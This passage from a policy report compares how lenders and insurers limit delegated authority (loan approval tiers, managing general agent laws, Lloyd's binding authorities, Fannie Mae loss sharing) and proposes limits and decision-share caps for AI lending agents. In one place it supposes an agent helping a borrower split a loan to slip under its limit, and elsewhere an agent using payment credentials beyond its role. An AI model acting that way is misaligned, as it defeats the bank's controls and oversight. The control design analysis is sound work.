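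A tested backup costs less than dividing the work permanently. Each bank could keep using A and prepare to switch to B, as DORA's exit-plan rules require for critical functions. But if A fails and twenty banks all plan to switch to B, B may not have enough computing power to serve them all at once. The ECB has recommended collective contingency planning and mapping of supply chains, according to EconoTimes. A supervisor that collected all the exit plans could count how many relied on B, then ask B how many banks it could take on in a day.

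## How do lenders and insurers limit the authority they delegate?

A bank that connects a vendor's system to its loan records still has to decide what the system may do alone, even if the bank supervises the vendor or keeps a second one in reserve. Lenders and insurers have long faced the same question about people. They let loan officers, outside underwriting firms and partner lenders commit their money, within written limits on the size, type and total amount of the commitments each may approve.

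### A loan officer's approval limit

In June, the bulletin *Credit Risk* (2026) announced a new OCC handbook on lending for bank examiners. According to the OCC, a bank's lending policy usually sets out who may approve loans, change their terms or grant exceptions. Each approver has a limit, which may be a dollar amount or a percentage of the bank's capital.

Many banks set these limits in tiers. A junior officer might approve loans of up to $50,000, a senior officer loans of up to $500,000, and a committee anything larger. The board generally reviews any commercial loan big enough to damage the bank if the borrower defaulted. A small loan can also go to a higher tier if the borrower has a poor history or the loan breaks one of the bank's own rules.

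A single officer decides quickly and is clearly accountable, but the bank relies on that person's honesty and skill. A committee pools its members' knowledge but is slower and less accountable. The OCC doesn't recommend one arrangement over another.

A loan officer who could also pay out the money could ignore the approval limit. Someone authorized to approve $50,000 could send $5 million to a friend and then alter the records. Banks therefore usually have funds released by staff who do not report to the lending managers.

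Banks already delegate some approvals to software on similar terms, using fixed cut-offs and sending doubtful applications to staff. The OCC tells examiners to watch for vague policies, such as one that allows loans to businesses with a "reasonable" operating history. Someone has to choose a number of years before a conventional program can apply that rule, but a language model can apply it using its own interpretation of "reasonable", and the bank may not notice that nobody chose the standard.

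### Managing general agents

A managing general agent is an outside firm that runs part of an insurer's business. It may underwrite, issue policies, collect premiums, pay claims and negotiate reinsurance, according to the *State Licensing Handbook* of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). An insurer can use one to enter a specialised market, such as cover for lorries in Texas, without opening an office there.

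This delegation is dangerous because the agent often earns a commission on each policy it sells, while the insurer pays the claims, perhaps years later. Transit Casualty, a Missouri company known for insuring buses, let managing general agents write many other kinds of business in its name, and it collapsed in 1985. Mission Insurance in California and Integrity Insurance in New Jersey were in liquidation by 1987. *Failed Promises*, a congressional subcommittee's 1990 report on its investigation of these failures, listed excessive reliance on managing general agents among the common causes, along with underpricing, inadequate reserves and fraud.

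Most states have adopted a version of the NAIC's model law on managing general agents or something similar, according to PropertyCasualty360's *What insurance pros should know about MGA regulation* (2020). Minnesota passed its law in 1991. The 2014 edition, the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Managing General Agents*, covers a firm that manages part of an insurer's business and underwrites premiums worth at least 5% of the insurer's surplus (what it owns minus what it owes) in a quarter or a year. The firm must also either handle claims above an amount set by the state or negotiate reinsurance. A similar Illinois law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Managing general agents and retrospective compensation agreements*, sets the thresholds at 5% in a quarter or 8% in a year.

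An agent that writes $5 million of premiums in a quarter for an insurer with a surplus of $100 million would therefore reach the threshold in either state. Both laws require insurers to check every quarter whether any agent has crossed it. The check is useful because an agent's role can grow one policy at a time without anyone deciding to extend its authority.

Once the law applies, the written contract must state the maximum annual premium, the maximum liability, the types of risk the agent may accept, the exclusions, the territory and how the agent will calculate prices. The law leaves nearly all of these numbers to the insurer, but it does limit the claims an agent may pay without the insurer's prior approval. The agent and insurer agree on a maximum claim, which can be no more than 1% of surplus, or $1 million in this example.

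The insurer must review the agent's underwriting and claims work on site at least twice a year. It may end the contract for cause by written notice, and it can suspend the agent's underwriting authority while they dispute the cause. These powers matter because both laws treat the agent's acts as the insurer's own, so an insurer may have to honour a policy that its agent should not have sold.

The laws also address the agent's incentives. An agent that shares in the profits and decides how much to hold in reserve for future claims could reserve too little, report a profit and collect its share before the claims arrive. Illinois makes such an agent wait one year for its share of profits on property insurance and five years on casualty insurance, where claims take longer to emerge. Minnesota has the same delays and forbids insurers to let the agent set the reserves.

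Illinois has one rule that resembles a concentration limit. An insurer based there needs the state's permission before the premiums it writes through managing general agents in a year can equal or exceed its capital and surplus. The rule counts all the insurer's agents together, so the insurer can't avoid it by splitting the business among several small agents. But the insurer gets permission automatically if the state doesn't object within 45 days, and premiums are a poor measure of what the insurer could lose.

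### Binding authorities at Lloyd's

Lloyd's of London is an insurance market in which groups of investors, called syndicates, take on risks. Syndicates often authorise outside firms, known as coverholders, to issue policies on their behalf. Coverholders brought in about 28% of the market's premiums in 2011, according to i-law's *Delegated Underwriting*.

The Lloyd's Market Association's *Binding Authority Agreement* (2018) is a standard contract for coverholders outside the United States and Canada. The parties fill in the types of insurance, the territory and the largest sum the coverholder may insure on one policy. The coverholder may not insure war, nuclear or financial guarantee risks unless the parties agree otherwise. The contract also limits total premiums, and the coverholder must warn the syndicates if premiums seem likely to pass an agreed percentage of that limit.

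A premium limit alone can let a coverholder insure more property by charging too little. Suppose a coverholder may insure houses for up to $1 million each and collect up to $2 million in premiums. If it charges $2,000 a house, it can insure 1,000 houses for a total of $1 billion. If it underprices and charges $1,000, it can insure 2,000 houses for $2 billion without breaching either limit. The Lloyd's contract guards against this by specifying how to calculate premiums and by capping the coverholder's total exposure, which the parties could define as, for example, everything insured in one flood zone.

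The contract names the individuals who may commit the syndicates' money, and the coverholder can't pass this authority on to another firm or to one of its own branches. The coverholder may issue policies through an automated online system only if the syndicates agree to the system in writing.

A coverholder with claims authority may settle claims up to a set amount, but it must refer any claim it thinks the syndicates should refuse, however small. Wrongly refusing a claim can harm a customer and the syndicates' reputation, even though it saves money at first. Most limits on loan officers, by contrast, apply only to approvals, so they don't protect a sound borrower whom the officer turns away.

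The syndicates may inspect the coverholder's records and systems at any time during business hours, and the coverholder must keep its records for at least seven years. If the coverholder breaks any term of the contract, or another company takes it over, the syndicates may end its authority immediately, but the policies it has already issued normally stay in force until they expire.

### When the delegate shares the losses

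Fannie Mae also guarantees loans on blocks of flats, mostly through a scheme in which approved lenders underwrite the loans. Under its *Multifamily Selling and Servicing Guide* (2026), a lender may approve a loan on its own if the loan meets all of Fannie Mae's underwriting standards. Otherwise, the lender needs Fannie Mae's approval before it fixes the interest rate. About 40% of the deals in 2025 used delegated underwriting (Fannie Mae, 2026), so the company presumably reviewed most of the others first.

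The lenders also bear part of the losses. According to Fannie Mae's *2024 Form 10-K*, its annual report, there are two main arrangements. In one, the lender bears a third of any loss. In the other, it bears all of the loss up to 5% of the unpaid balance, a quarter of any loss between 5% and 25%, and a tenth of anything above that. The lender's total under this tiered arrangement can't exceed 20% of the original loan. For a loan with $10 million unpaid, the lender would pay:

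| Total loss | Lender's share if it bears a third | Lender's share if tiered |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | $0.17 million | $0.5 million |
| $3 million | $1 million | $1.05 million |
| $6 million | $2 million | $1.35 million |

A lender has more reason to avoid small losses under the tiered arrangement, and more reason to avoid very large ones when it bears a flat third of any loss. Under both arrangements, the lender shares the loss without Fannie Mae having to prove that it was careless.

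In the first nine months of 2025, Fannie Mae (2025) had $373 million in credit losses on these loans and expected to recover $125 million of that, mainly from its lenders. This is good evidence that the scheme spreads losses, but showing that it also leads lenders to choose better loans would require comparing them with similar lenders that bear no losses.

### Spending limits for AI agents

Payment companies began to offer limits for AI agents in 2025, mainly for agents that shop. In April, Visa announced a service that lets customers set spending limits and conditions for an agent using their card. In September, Google published a payments protocol in which a customer signs a digital "mandate" that can include a maximum price. The same month, Stripe and OpenAI introduced a payment token that works only with one seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. An agent can't spend the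 token elsewhere, even if it concludes that the customer would want it to.

Banks have published much less about what their AI agents may approve, though they seldom publish their staff's approval limits either. The OCC's November framework covers permitted actions, risk tiers and what happens when an agent fails. Morrison Foerster says that for more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may document and test how it would detect a failure, contain it and suspend the system.

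Suppose a bank lets an AI agent approve small-business loans of up to $25,000 each and $2 million a day in total. The bank could use the older contracts as a guide to what other terms to set for the agent.

| Term | Existing example | Term for the lending agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Lloyd's: types of insurance and territory | Approve unsecured loans to businesses in one state, with no power to pay out money or change records |
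| Limit per decision | Lloyd's: largest sum insured | $25,000 |
| Cumulative limit | Lloyd's: total premiums and exposure | $2 million a day, with a warning to staff at $1.5 million |
| Mandatory referral | Fannie Mae: loans outside its standards | Larger loans, exceptions to policy and a sample of refusals go to an officer |
| Logging | Lloyd's: seven years of records, open to audit | Save each application, the data used, the model version and the decision |
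| Revocation | State laws: suspension during a dispute | Staff can switch off the agent's access at once, without giving a reason |
| Loss sharing by the supplier | Fannie Mae: lender bears about a third | Vendor pays an agreed share of the losses on loans the agent approved |

### What each limit stops

The $25,000 limit prevents one bad decision from causing a large loss. If a fraudster with forged accounts asks for $2 million, the application goes to an officer. With only the daily limit, the agent could lend the fraudster the whole day's allowance.

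The daily limit reduces the damage from a repeated mistake. Suppose a faulty update makes the agent approve everyone, and 4,000 businesses apply overnight for an average of $20,000 each. Every loan is below $25,000, so without a daily limit the bank would have promised $80 million by morning. With the limit, the agent stops after about 100 loans, at $2 million. But if staff take five days to notice the fault, the total could still reach $10 million. The bank should therefore base the daily limit on a realistic estimate of how long it would take to discover a problem.

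A borrower can get around the $25,000 limit by splitting a loan. If the bank's credit committee would refuse a builder $500,000, the builder can submit twenty applications for $25,000 each. The agent may approve all twenty, which together use only a quarter of the daily allowance. To prevent this, the bank needs a limit on the total it lends each borrower through the agent, counted over months rather than one day.

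The builder might respond by applying through twenty companies. The bank would then have to group borrowers who share an owner, an address or a bank account. The Basel rules on connected counterparties are a useful model, but the bank would need a threshold far below the 5% of core capital they use. An agent told to get customers their money quickly might even suggest splitting the loan. The software that adds up the loans should therefore be separate from the agent, which should not be able to change it.

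If the daily limit resets at midnight, the agent can approve $2 million just before and another $2 million just after, so a limit over any 24-hour period is safer. Ten copies of the agent, each with its own $2 million limit, could also approve $20 million a day. Minnesota and Illinois dealt with a similar problem by counting a managing general agent's business together with that of its affiliates. A bank could likewise apply one combined limit to all agents that use the same model.

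These limits can also delay sound loans. If businesses normally borrow $1.2 million a day through the agent, a $2 million limit will rarely cause delays. If they normally borrow $1.9 million, delays will be common, and managers will be tempted to raise the limit, as managers at JPMorgan did with their risk limits in 2012.

### Where an AI agent is easier or harder to limit than a firm

In one respect, an AI agent is easier to control than a managing general agent. An insurer may learn that its managing general agent has exceeded the premium limit only from a monthly account or a site visit, after the policies have been issued. A bank that uses an AI agent to approve loans can have separate software check each approval before it takes effect and reject any that would exceed a limit. This protection depends on the agent's access controls, because an agent that also holds credentials for the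 payment system could send money without making a loan.

Identifying who holds the authority is harder with an AI agent. The Lloyd's contract names individuals, and the coverholder must report when one of them leaves. A vendor can replace the model behind an agent without changing the product's name. A bank could grant authority to one version of a model and start each new version with a lower limit, as it would a newly hired loan officer. The ban on passing authority to others applies more directly to AI agents. If an agent can start other agents, those agents should be able to gather documents but not approve loans, or their approvals should count towards the original agent's limits.

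Referring applications to a person works only if that person has time to consider them. Suppose the agent refers 300 applications a day to two officers, and each application takes five minutes to read properly. The officers would need 25 hours a day but have about 16 between them. They will probably start signing whatever the agent recommends, even on loans above the $25,000 limit, which the agent was not supposed to decide. The bank would have to hire more officers, refer fewer loans or accept fewer applications.

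Referring every refusal, as Lloyd's does with claims, would add even more work. But referring a random sample would give some wrongly refused borrowers a second chance and let the bank estimate how many others were wrongly refused. Ideally, the officers would read the application before seeing the agent's recommendation.

A bank can switch an agent off in seconds, but loans the agent has already approved remain, which is the same weakness revocation has at Lloyd's. The bank could gain time by waiting a day between approval and payment, though its ability to withdraw an offer would depend on the terms and the law. It also needs staff or another system to take over the remaining applications, or managers may hesitate to switch the agent off.

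Auditors of delegated underwriting have started to ask about AI. The Lloyd's Market Association's guidance on coverholder audits (2025) lists a firm's AI procedures and any AI insurance policy among the documents for the auditor, but only "if in place", so a coverholder with neither could apparently just tell the auditor that.

### Could an AI vendor share the losses?

An AI agent has no money of its own to lose, so any loss sharing has to involve its vendor. A vendor that earned a fee for each approved loan would have much the same incentive as the managing general agents of the 1980s. The bank could instead pay for each application, approved or not, and hold back part of the fee until it knew how the loans had performed. Illinois's one-year and five-year delays on profit shares are a precedent for holding back part of the fee.

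Making the vendor bear a third of the losses, as some of Fannie Mae's lenders do, would be a much bigger step. AI vendors' standard contracts typically limit their liability to roughly what the customer has paid them. A vendor could also fairly object that it doesn't control the bank's lending policy, its choice of customers or the state of the economy, whereas Fannie's lenders choose the loans within Fannie's standards. Under a narrower arrangement, the vendor might bear only losses above the level it predicted in testing, or only those that followed an update.

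A shared vendor might also be unable to pay if many banks had losses at once. Suppose twenty banks each have $400 million of loans that one vendor's model approved, and a fault in the model adds losses of 5%. Each bank loses an extra $20 million. If the vendor must cover a third of that, it owes each bank about $6.7 million, or about $133 million in total. Fannie sets loss-sharing limits partly according to each lender's finances, and Illinois requires managing general agents to post a bond and carry insurance against their own errors. A bank that relied on its AI vendor to share losses would need similar security and would need to know how many other banks the vendor had promised to pay.

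## How could a cap on one AI model's share of decisions be set and measured?

If an AI vendor can't pay for its model's mistakes, the bank that relied on the model has to absorb the loss. A regulator could set a cap by working out how many decisions can rest on one model before the losses from its failure would seriously damage the bank.

No published proposal seems to set out such a cap in full, so the method below was put together for this report. It follows the logic of limits on large loans and takes some of its parts from academic proposals.

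### What researchers have proposed

The proposal closest in form to a cap on decisions is a cap on training data. In *Smart Data Portfolios*, Yalta and Yalta (2025) suggest that a regulator could group connected data suppliers and limit each group's share of a model's training data, with the Basel exposure rules as precedent. They offer the idea as an illustration and leave regulators to choose the limit.

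Meng and Chen (2026) suggest numerical limits in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, which has the same title as the report by Cecchetti and colleagues. They study investors whose AI systems receive similar signals about what an asset is worth. For systemically important firms, they tentatively suggest a ceiling of 0.5 on the correlation between those signals. They also propose limiting how much weight an investor gives to AI rather than to human judgment. In their simulation of 500 institutional investors, capping that weight at 0.7 cut price volatility by 26%, while the correlation ceiling brought only a modest improvement.

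These figures come from a simulated market in which each sale moves the price for everyone else, so they are a poor guide to the right numbers for lending. A ceiling on correlation also doesn't cap a model's share of decisions, because a bank could comply while letting one unusual model decide every loan.

Others have suggested limits that apply across a whole market. Hedden and Raghavan mention a proposal to ban any one company's algorithm from dominating a sector of hiring or lending, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) suggests that regulators could limit the dominance of individual models. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes enforceable limits on how much agency developers may build into AI systems, which would restrict an agent's authority but not its share of decisions.

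### From a tolerable loss to a maximum share

The cap depends on how much the bank can afford to lose and how much it would lose if it relied on one model for everything:

maximum share = tolerable loss / (volume × added loss rate if the model fails)

The volume is the amount the bank lends before it notices that the model has failed and replaces it. The added loss rate is the extra loss on each dollar lent during that time.

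Suppose a bank has $2 billion of capital, and its regulator decides that the failure of one model should cost the bank no more than 10% of that, or $200 million. The bank lends $20 billion a year and would need a year to notice and replace a failing model. A failure adds 5 percentage points to the default rate, and the bank loses 60% of each loan that defaults, so it loses an extra 3% of the money lent on the model's decisions. If one model decided all the lending, its failure would cost $600 million. The model can therefore decide at most 200/600, or one third, of the lending.

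The result depends heavily on how bad a failure the regulator assumes:

| Added defaults if the model fails | Cost if one model decides everything | Maximum share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | $120 million | No cap needed |
| 2 points | $240 million | 83% |
| 5 points | $600 million | 33% |
| 10 points | $1.2 billion | 17% |

This assumption is the weakest part of the method, because nobody knows how badly a lending model built on today's AI might fail. If each bank chose its own figure, a bank that wanted to use a model more could assume a milder failure, much as JPMorgan's new value-at-risk model halved its measured risk in 2012. The regulator could instead set a standard figure for each type of loan. The figure would be crude, like Basel's discounts for collateral, but banks couldn't adjust it.

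The regulator also chooses how large a loss to tolerate. If it used the Basel ceiling of a quarter of capital, the bank could lose $500 million and the cap would be 83%. A lower loss limit seems wiser for a model, because one trained in good years is most likely to fail in a recession, when the bank is already losing money on other loans.

The sooner a bank can notice and replace a failing model, the higher its cap. If this bank needed six months, the volume would be $10 billion and the cap two thirds. If it needed three years, the volume would be $60 billion and the cap one ninth. A regulator would want evidence that the bank could act within the time it assumed.

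An insurer could measure volume by expected claims. Suppose it can tolerate losing $50 million of its $500 million in capital, and it prices policies on which it expects to pay $1 billion of claims a year. If a failing model underestimated claims by 10%, relying on it for every policy would cost $100 million, so the cap would be half of expected claims. Hurricane cover would need a different calculation, because the insurer might lose nothing for years and then lose far more than 10% at once.

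### Which decisions to count

The $20 billion includes several kinds of lending, and some may carry much more risk per dollar than others. Suppose $15 billion is mortgages, on which a failure would cost 1% because the bank can sell the houses. The other $5 billion is unsecured loans, on which a failure would cost 9%. The total is still $600 million, with $150 million from mortgages and $450 million from unsecured loans.

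A model that decided every mortgage would have a 75% share by money, far above the cap of one third, but its failure would cost only $150 million. A model that decided half the unsecured loans would be well under the cap at 12.5%, but its failure would cost $225 million, more than the bank can tolerate. When loans differ this much, the regulator should cap the dollar loss directly, because a percentage is a convenient summary only when the loans are alike.

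The measure should count refusals as well as approvals, at the amount the applicant asked for. If it counted only approved loans, a model that wrongly refused half its applicants would appear to have a smaller share of decisions than one that approved them.

Weighting decisions by money protects the bank but may do little for applicants. Suppose loans under $10,000 make up a fifth of every bank's lending, and every bank gives them all to the same model. Each bank is within a cap of one third, yet anyone who needs $5,000 is assessed by the same model at every bank. To prevent this, the regulator would need a second cap for each type of loan, based on the number of applicants.

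### When a person signs the decision

A bank could try to avoid the cap by having an officer sign every decision and reporting that people made them all.

Some human reviewers don't always follow a model's recommendations. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, reports an experiment in which judges followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and several other studies that found frequent overrides. It also cites a laboratory study in which people who saw an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases.

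People have much less influence when there are too many cases to read. The positions in Bommasani and colleagues' hiring data averaged 2,404 applications, so a rejection by the vendor's model was usually final. Earlier research they cite covered positions with fewer applications, where employers still short-listed between 18% and 31% of the applicants ranked in the bottom half. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output, and found that when humans still reviewed code, they increasingly approved it without comment.

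The most relevant evidence on lending comes from *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company's AI model recommends whether to approve each loan, how much to lend and on what terms. A loan officer then meets online with the applicant and the employee handling the application, typically for about 30 minutes, and makes the final decision. Chen and colleagues compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the company would have earned by following the model.

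On average, the officers' changes raised profits. The gains were larger when officers used information that is hard to put into a model, such as whether a borrower's family would help with repayment. They were smaller at the busiest hours, around national holidays, and when the officer and borrower came from the same place. The study covers only approved loans, so it can't show whether officers approved or refused the right applicants.

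Other experiments suggest that involving a person does not always improve the decision. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large German savings bank that gave its bankers the final say over AI investment advice. The bankers changed the advice significantly, but its average quality stayed about the same. Customers were still more likely to follow advice when a banker had been involved, apparently because they trusted it more, not because they expected it to be better. A banker who passes on a model's mistake could therefore make customers more likely to act on it.

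A bank's instructions to its reviewers also affect their decisions. In a field experiment described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations rather than accept them automatically. But *Crediting Humans* (2025), a study of consumer lending, points out that organisations also use human reviewers to assign accountability and liability, and a reviewer can serve that purpose without changing any decisions.

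### Measuring how much the model decides

An override rate is a poor measure of who decides. An officer who agrees with 98% of a good model's recommendations may have checked every one, and an officer can reach a 10% override rate by rejecting recommendations at random without checking any. Some apparent overrides also leave the decision unchanged. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes a log that would separate these from edits that change the decision. If a claims handler rewrites an AI agent's explanation but keeps its decision on coverage, the log marks the original intent as preserved. For a cap, only edits that replace the decision should count as overrides.

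A better test is to plant errors. Meng and Chen propose regular override tests, like the proficiency checks pilots take. A bank could insert 200 recommendations it knows to be wrong into its officers' normal work and, before any money goes out, stop the ones they approve. If the officers catch 60, they miss 70%, and the bank should treat the model as determining 70% of the decisions they review.

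Suppose a model decides $5 billion of the bank's lending alone and makes recommendations on another $12 billion, which officers review. The officers decide the remaining $3 billion without it. If only automated decisions count, the model's share is 25%, which is within the cap of one third. After the test, its share is $5 billion plus 70% of $12 billion, or $13.4 billion out of $20 billion, which is 67% and about twice the cap.

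The planted errors should resemble a serious failure. Officers might easily spot a loan to a bankrupt company but miss a model slightly underestimating every restaurant's risk. Chen et al. and Yang et al. studied reviewers working with models in normal use, so their results don't show how many errors people would catch if the model suddenly got worse.

A bank could also relabel the model's work as something other than a decision. It might call a model that rejects 40% of applications before any officer sees them a "completeness check", or one that works out applicants' incomes "document processing". To prevent this, the regulator can count a decision towards a model's share whenever a different output from that model would have changed the outcome, whatever the bank calls the step. A loan that passes through an income-reading model and a scoring model then counts in full towards both, so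 the shares can add up to more than 100%. Counting the loan twice is correct because a serious failure in either model could lead to a bad loan.

### When two models count as one

Hiring a second vendor would not be enough on its own to keep the bank's losses within its tolerance. Suppose the bank splits its lending equally between models A and B. If A fails, the bank loses $300 million on A's half, which is already more than it can tolerate. If there is a 50% chance that B fails when A does, the expected loss is $300 million plus half of another $300 million, or $450 million.

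Adding vendors would not solve the problem if their models remained this likely to fail together. With ten equal models, if A fails and each of the other nine has a 50% chance of failing too, the expected loss is still $330 million, and adding more models would never bring it below $300 million. If that chance were only 10%, four equal models would reduce the expected loss to $195 million, though two of them failing together would still cost $300 million.

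A test for connected models could follow the Basel test for connected borrowers by checking first for control and then for signs that the models fail together.

Two models should normally count as one if they share a base model, or if one provider can change or withdraw both. The bank could try to rebut this with evidence, as it can with connected borrowers. The earlier experiments on face photographs give some reason to allow this, because sharing a base model did not always make errors more alike. But differences in the models' errors would not protect the bank if the provider shut down both models or sent both a faulty update, so the bank would also need to show that it could keep using the old version of one of them.

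The bank needs to test how models from different providers behave. It could run two models on several thousand past applications with known outcomes, then on altered versions that might imitate a recession, a new kind of fraud, or a change in the format of payslips. The bank would then count how many of the alterations that badly damaged one model's accuracy also damaged the other's. Comparing only their everyday mistakes would not be enough, because the cap is meant to protect the bank from rare failures in which many decisions go wrong at once.

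The regulator would have to choose a threshold. Basel uses 50% in several of its tests for connected borrowers, but that would be too lenient here because two models just below the threshold could each decide a third of the bank's lending, and the failure of one would cost almost $300 million on average. A 20% threshold would keep the average cost below about $240 million. Applying it would require many different alterations, because five or ten would give only a rough estimate.

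### Hidden connections and combined models

A bank may not know where its vendors' models came from. *Three Ceilings* (2026), which examines markets for expert services, argues that disclosure of a model's origins must come before any regulation based on them. It proposes that a model used to check another's work should share no base model, training data or provider with it, a rule it describes as verifiable in principle. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) suggests that firms could report a "model diversity ratio" alongside their other risk measures, but warns that calculating the similarity between models in real time requires access to vendors' proprietary information.

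A regulator could put the burden on vendors by treating all models of undisclosed origin as one model, as the Federal Reserve does with unidentified issuers in investment pools. A vendor that refused to disclose its base model would then be less attractive to banks. The behavioural test also requires only the models' answers, not their code, so it could find some connections that vendors had not disclosed.

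Tests on past applications could overstate the danger in some markets. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates language models choosing freight carriers. At first the models favoured the same carriers, but those carriers filled up and raised their prices, which pushed some of the business elsewhere. Concentration still settled at 2.4 times the level random choice would produce. A bank can't count on much of this correction, because a borrower whom the model wrongly considers safe doesn't run out of capacity or raise prices in the same way.

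A cap should treat combined models differently from single ones. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates and compared three arrangements. An ensemble that averaged many independent estimates chose the best people, separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. If the cap counted an ensemble as one model, it would restrict the most accurate of the three.

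The regulator could instead consider the loss if one member of the ensemble fails. Suppose the bank averages three models' scores, and the failure of one adds 1 percentage point to the default rate rather than 5. The bank would lose $120 million, so it could use the ensemble for all its lending. This works only if the three models tend to fail at different times. The software that averages the scores needs the same scrutiny as the models, because an error there would affect every loan.

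### One bank's share and the whole market's

A cap on a model's share of each bank's lending decisions also limits its share of the market. If ten banks each let a model decide no more than a third of their lending, it can't decide more than a third of their combined lending. If the banks have different caps, the model's market share can't exceed the highest cap.

A cap that applied only to the whole market would not protect individual banks. Three of the ten banks could hand all their lending decisions to the same model, giving it 30% of the market. If the model failed, each of the three would lose $600 million. A market-wide cap would also be awkward to enforce, because a competitor's new contract could put a bank in breach, and the regulator would then have to decide which of the two should cut back.

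A cap on each bank's reliance on any one model can spread a failure to more banks. Suppose three banks each use a different model for all their lending, and one model's failure costs its bank $600 million. If a cap of one third makes each bank divide its lending among the same three models, the same failure costs each bank $200 million. The total loss is unchanged and no bank is in serious danger, which is an improvement. But the banks have become more alike, and all three may cut back their lending at once.

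*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* cites a warning from the Financial Stability Board that overly prescriptive diversity rules could make firms more similar by narrowing the range of algorithms they may use. A regulator could reduce this effect by setting a lower cap for models that many banks already use. It would need reports from every bank to identify those models.

### The cost of using a worse model

The most obvious objection to a cap is that it can force a bank to replace good decisions with worse ones. In *Rise of the Machines*, a randomized experiment on car loans, algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. A bank that met its cap by having human underwriters decide more loans would lose some of that advantage.

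Suppose that 2% of the loans made by the example bank's model normally default, and that people would do worse by the same margin as in the car loan experiment, with about 2.15% defaulting. Moving two thirds of the lending, or $13.3 billion, to people would cost about $12 million a year in extra defaults, but it would reduce the loss from a failure of the model by $400 million. On these rough figures, the cap would save more than it costs if the model has more than about a 3% chance of failing in a given year. Salaries and less accurate pricing would raise the cost, while the danger of bankruptcy would strengthen the case for the cap.

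The bank could lose little accuracy by moving only simple, low-risk loans to officers. People and algorithms performed about equally on car loans of that kind, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones. The model would then keep the riskiest loans, on which its failure might do the most damage, so the regulator would again need to cap the dollar loss.

*Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) gives a general condition for when spreading decisions to a less accurate model is worthwhile. Let r₁ be the expected error of the better model and r₂ that of the worse one. Let ρ be the correlation between errors that one model makes on different cases, and let λ be the weight that society places on errors that come together, compared with ordinary errors. With many decisions and two models whose errors are unrelated, moving some decisions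 to the worse model reduces the total loss if

λ > (r₂ − r₁) / (2ρr₁)

If the weaker model has 20% more error and ρ is 0.05, λ has to be more than 2 for using that model to help. If λ is 4, the best share for the weaker model is about 23%. The threshold for λ rises if the two models' errors are related. It is 4 if they are half as closely related as the errors within the better model, and if they are just as closely related, using the weaker model never helps.

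This is a strong argument against requiring diversity for its own sake. It is weaker against a cap that counts connected models as one, because buying an inferior model with the same weaknesses would not help a bank comply.

### Reporting thresholds and capital charges

A regulator could require banks to report heavy reliance on one model without forbidding it. For example, a bank could report any group of connected models that decides more than a sixth of its lending, along with the results of its planted-error tests. Meng and Chen suggest that firms report how often people override their AI systems. A reporting rule would cost much less than a cap and would give regulators figures they now lack. Regulators would also not have to set a cap before anyone has measured how models fail.

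Crossing a threshold can also trigger additional duties. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), which is about competition between AI companies, would require a provider to treat its customers equally if four conditions were all met: the customers depend heavily on the provider, with a score above 0.5; they face high switching costs; the provider competes with them; and it has demonstrably discriminated between them. A financial regulator could similarly impose duties only when a high decision share coincides with other warning signs, such as the lack of a tested replacement. This would spare banks whose reliance on a model does little harm, but each added condition gives banks something else to dispute.

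With a capital charge, the regulator could let a bank exceed the cap if it held more capital. The example bank would have to hold additional capital equal to any loss above $200 million that a model's failure would cause. If one model decided half the lending, the bank would need another $100 million, and if it decided all the lending, $400 million. In the second case, the bank would start with $2.4 billion of capital and have $1.8 billion after losing $600 million, the same amount that a bank that obeyed the cap would have after a failure.

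If this additional capital costs 10% a year, relying on the model entirely costs the bank $40 million a year, or about 0.3% of the $13.3 billion of lending above the cap. A bank would pay the charge if its model beat the alternatives by more than this, and would otherwise use the model less. Because the bank makes this comparison, the regulator doesn't have to judge which model is better.

The charge could also rise in steps. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points to the extra capital that regulators require from the most important global banks. Regulators sort those banks into five levels by importance and keep the top level empty to discourage any bank from growing into it. A similar empty level could deter banks from giving one model nearly all their decisions.

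Capital protects the bank's depositors but not its applicants. A bank could pay the charge and still wrongly refuse the same people as every other bank using the model. If the regulator is mainly concerned about exclusion, a cap based on the number of applicants would be more useful.

### A standby model and random assignment

A standby model leaves the main model's share unchanged but can shorten a failure. If the example bank could detect a failure and switch to another model within four months, it would make only about $6.7 billion of loans in that time. Even if one model decided every application, the bank would lose about $200 million, just within its limit. The standby could run in the background on the same applications, and the bank would notice a sudden rise in disagreements long before borrowers began to default. It would not detect a fault this way if both models shared it, because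 they would go on agreeing.

The bank could also send a random 5% of applications to a different model or to officers who can't see the main model's recommendation. If it makes a million loans a year, about 50,000 would come from this group. A recession would raise defaults in both groups, but if they rose much more among the main model's loans, the model would probably be the cause. The bank could check this within months by comparing the share of borrowers in each group who missed an early payment. If the second group's loans lost an extra 0.3% of the amount lent, the test would cost about $3 million a year.

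Random assignment might also correct some wrongful refusals. Hedden and Raghavan think perhaps the most compelling objection to relying on a single algorithm is the failure to explore, in which the algorithm never selects the people it has underestimated. They doubt that users would willingly accept a worse choice today to provide information for others later. Lenders have the same reason to avoid experimenting, especially if competitors can learn the results from borrowers' credit records. The regulator might therefore have to require random assignment from every lender, or allow a higher cap for those that do it.

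## Where do frontier AI agents differ from borrowers and scoring models?

A cap on one model's share of lending works best when the model's mistakes affect only the loans it decides, as a scoring model's do. An AI agent can also send money, change records and start other software, so most of the damage it could do may come from actions other than lending decisions. Regulators can adapt some of their tools for AI agents, but others depend on facts that are true only of loans and scores.

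### Harm depends on access

A bank can lose no more on a borrower than it has lent, and a scoring model can only return a number. The harm an AI agent can do depends on what it can access as well as how many decisions it makes.

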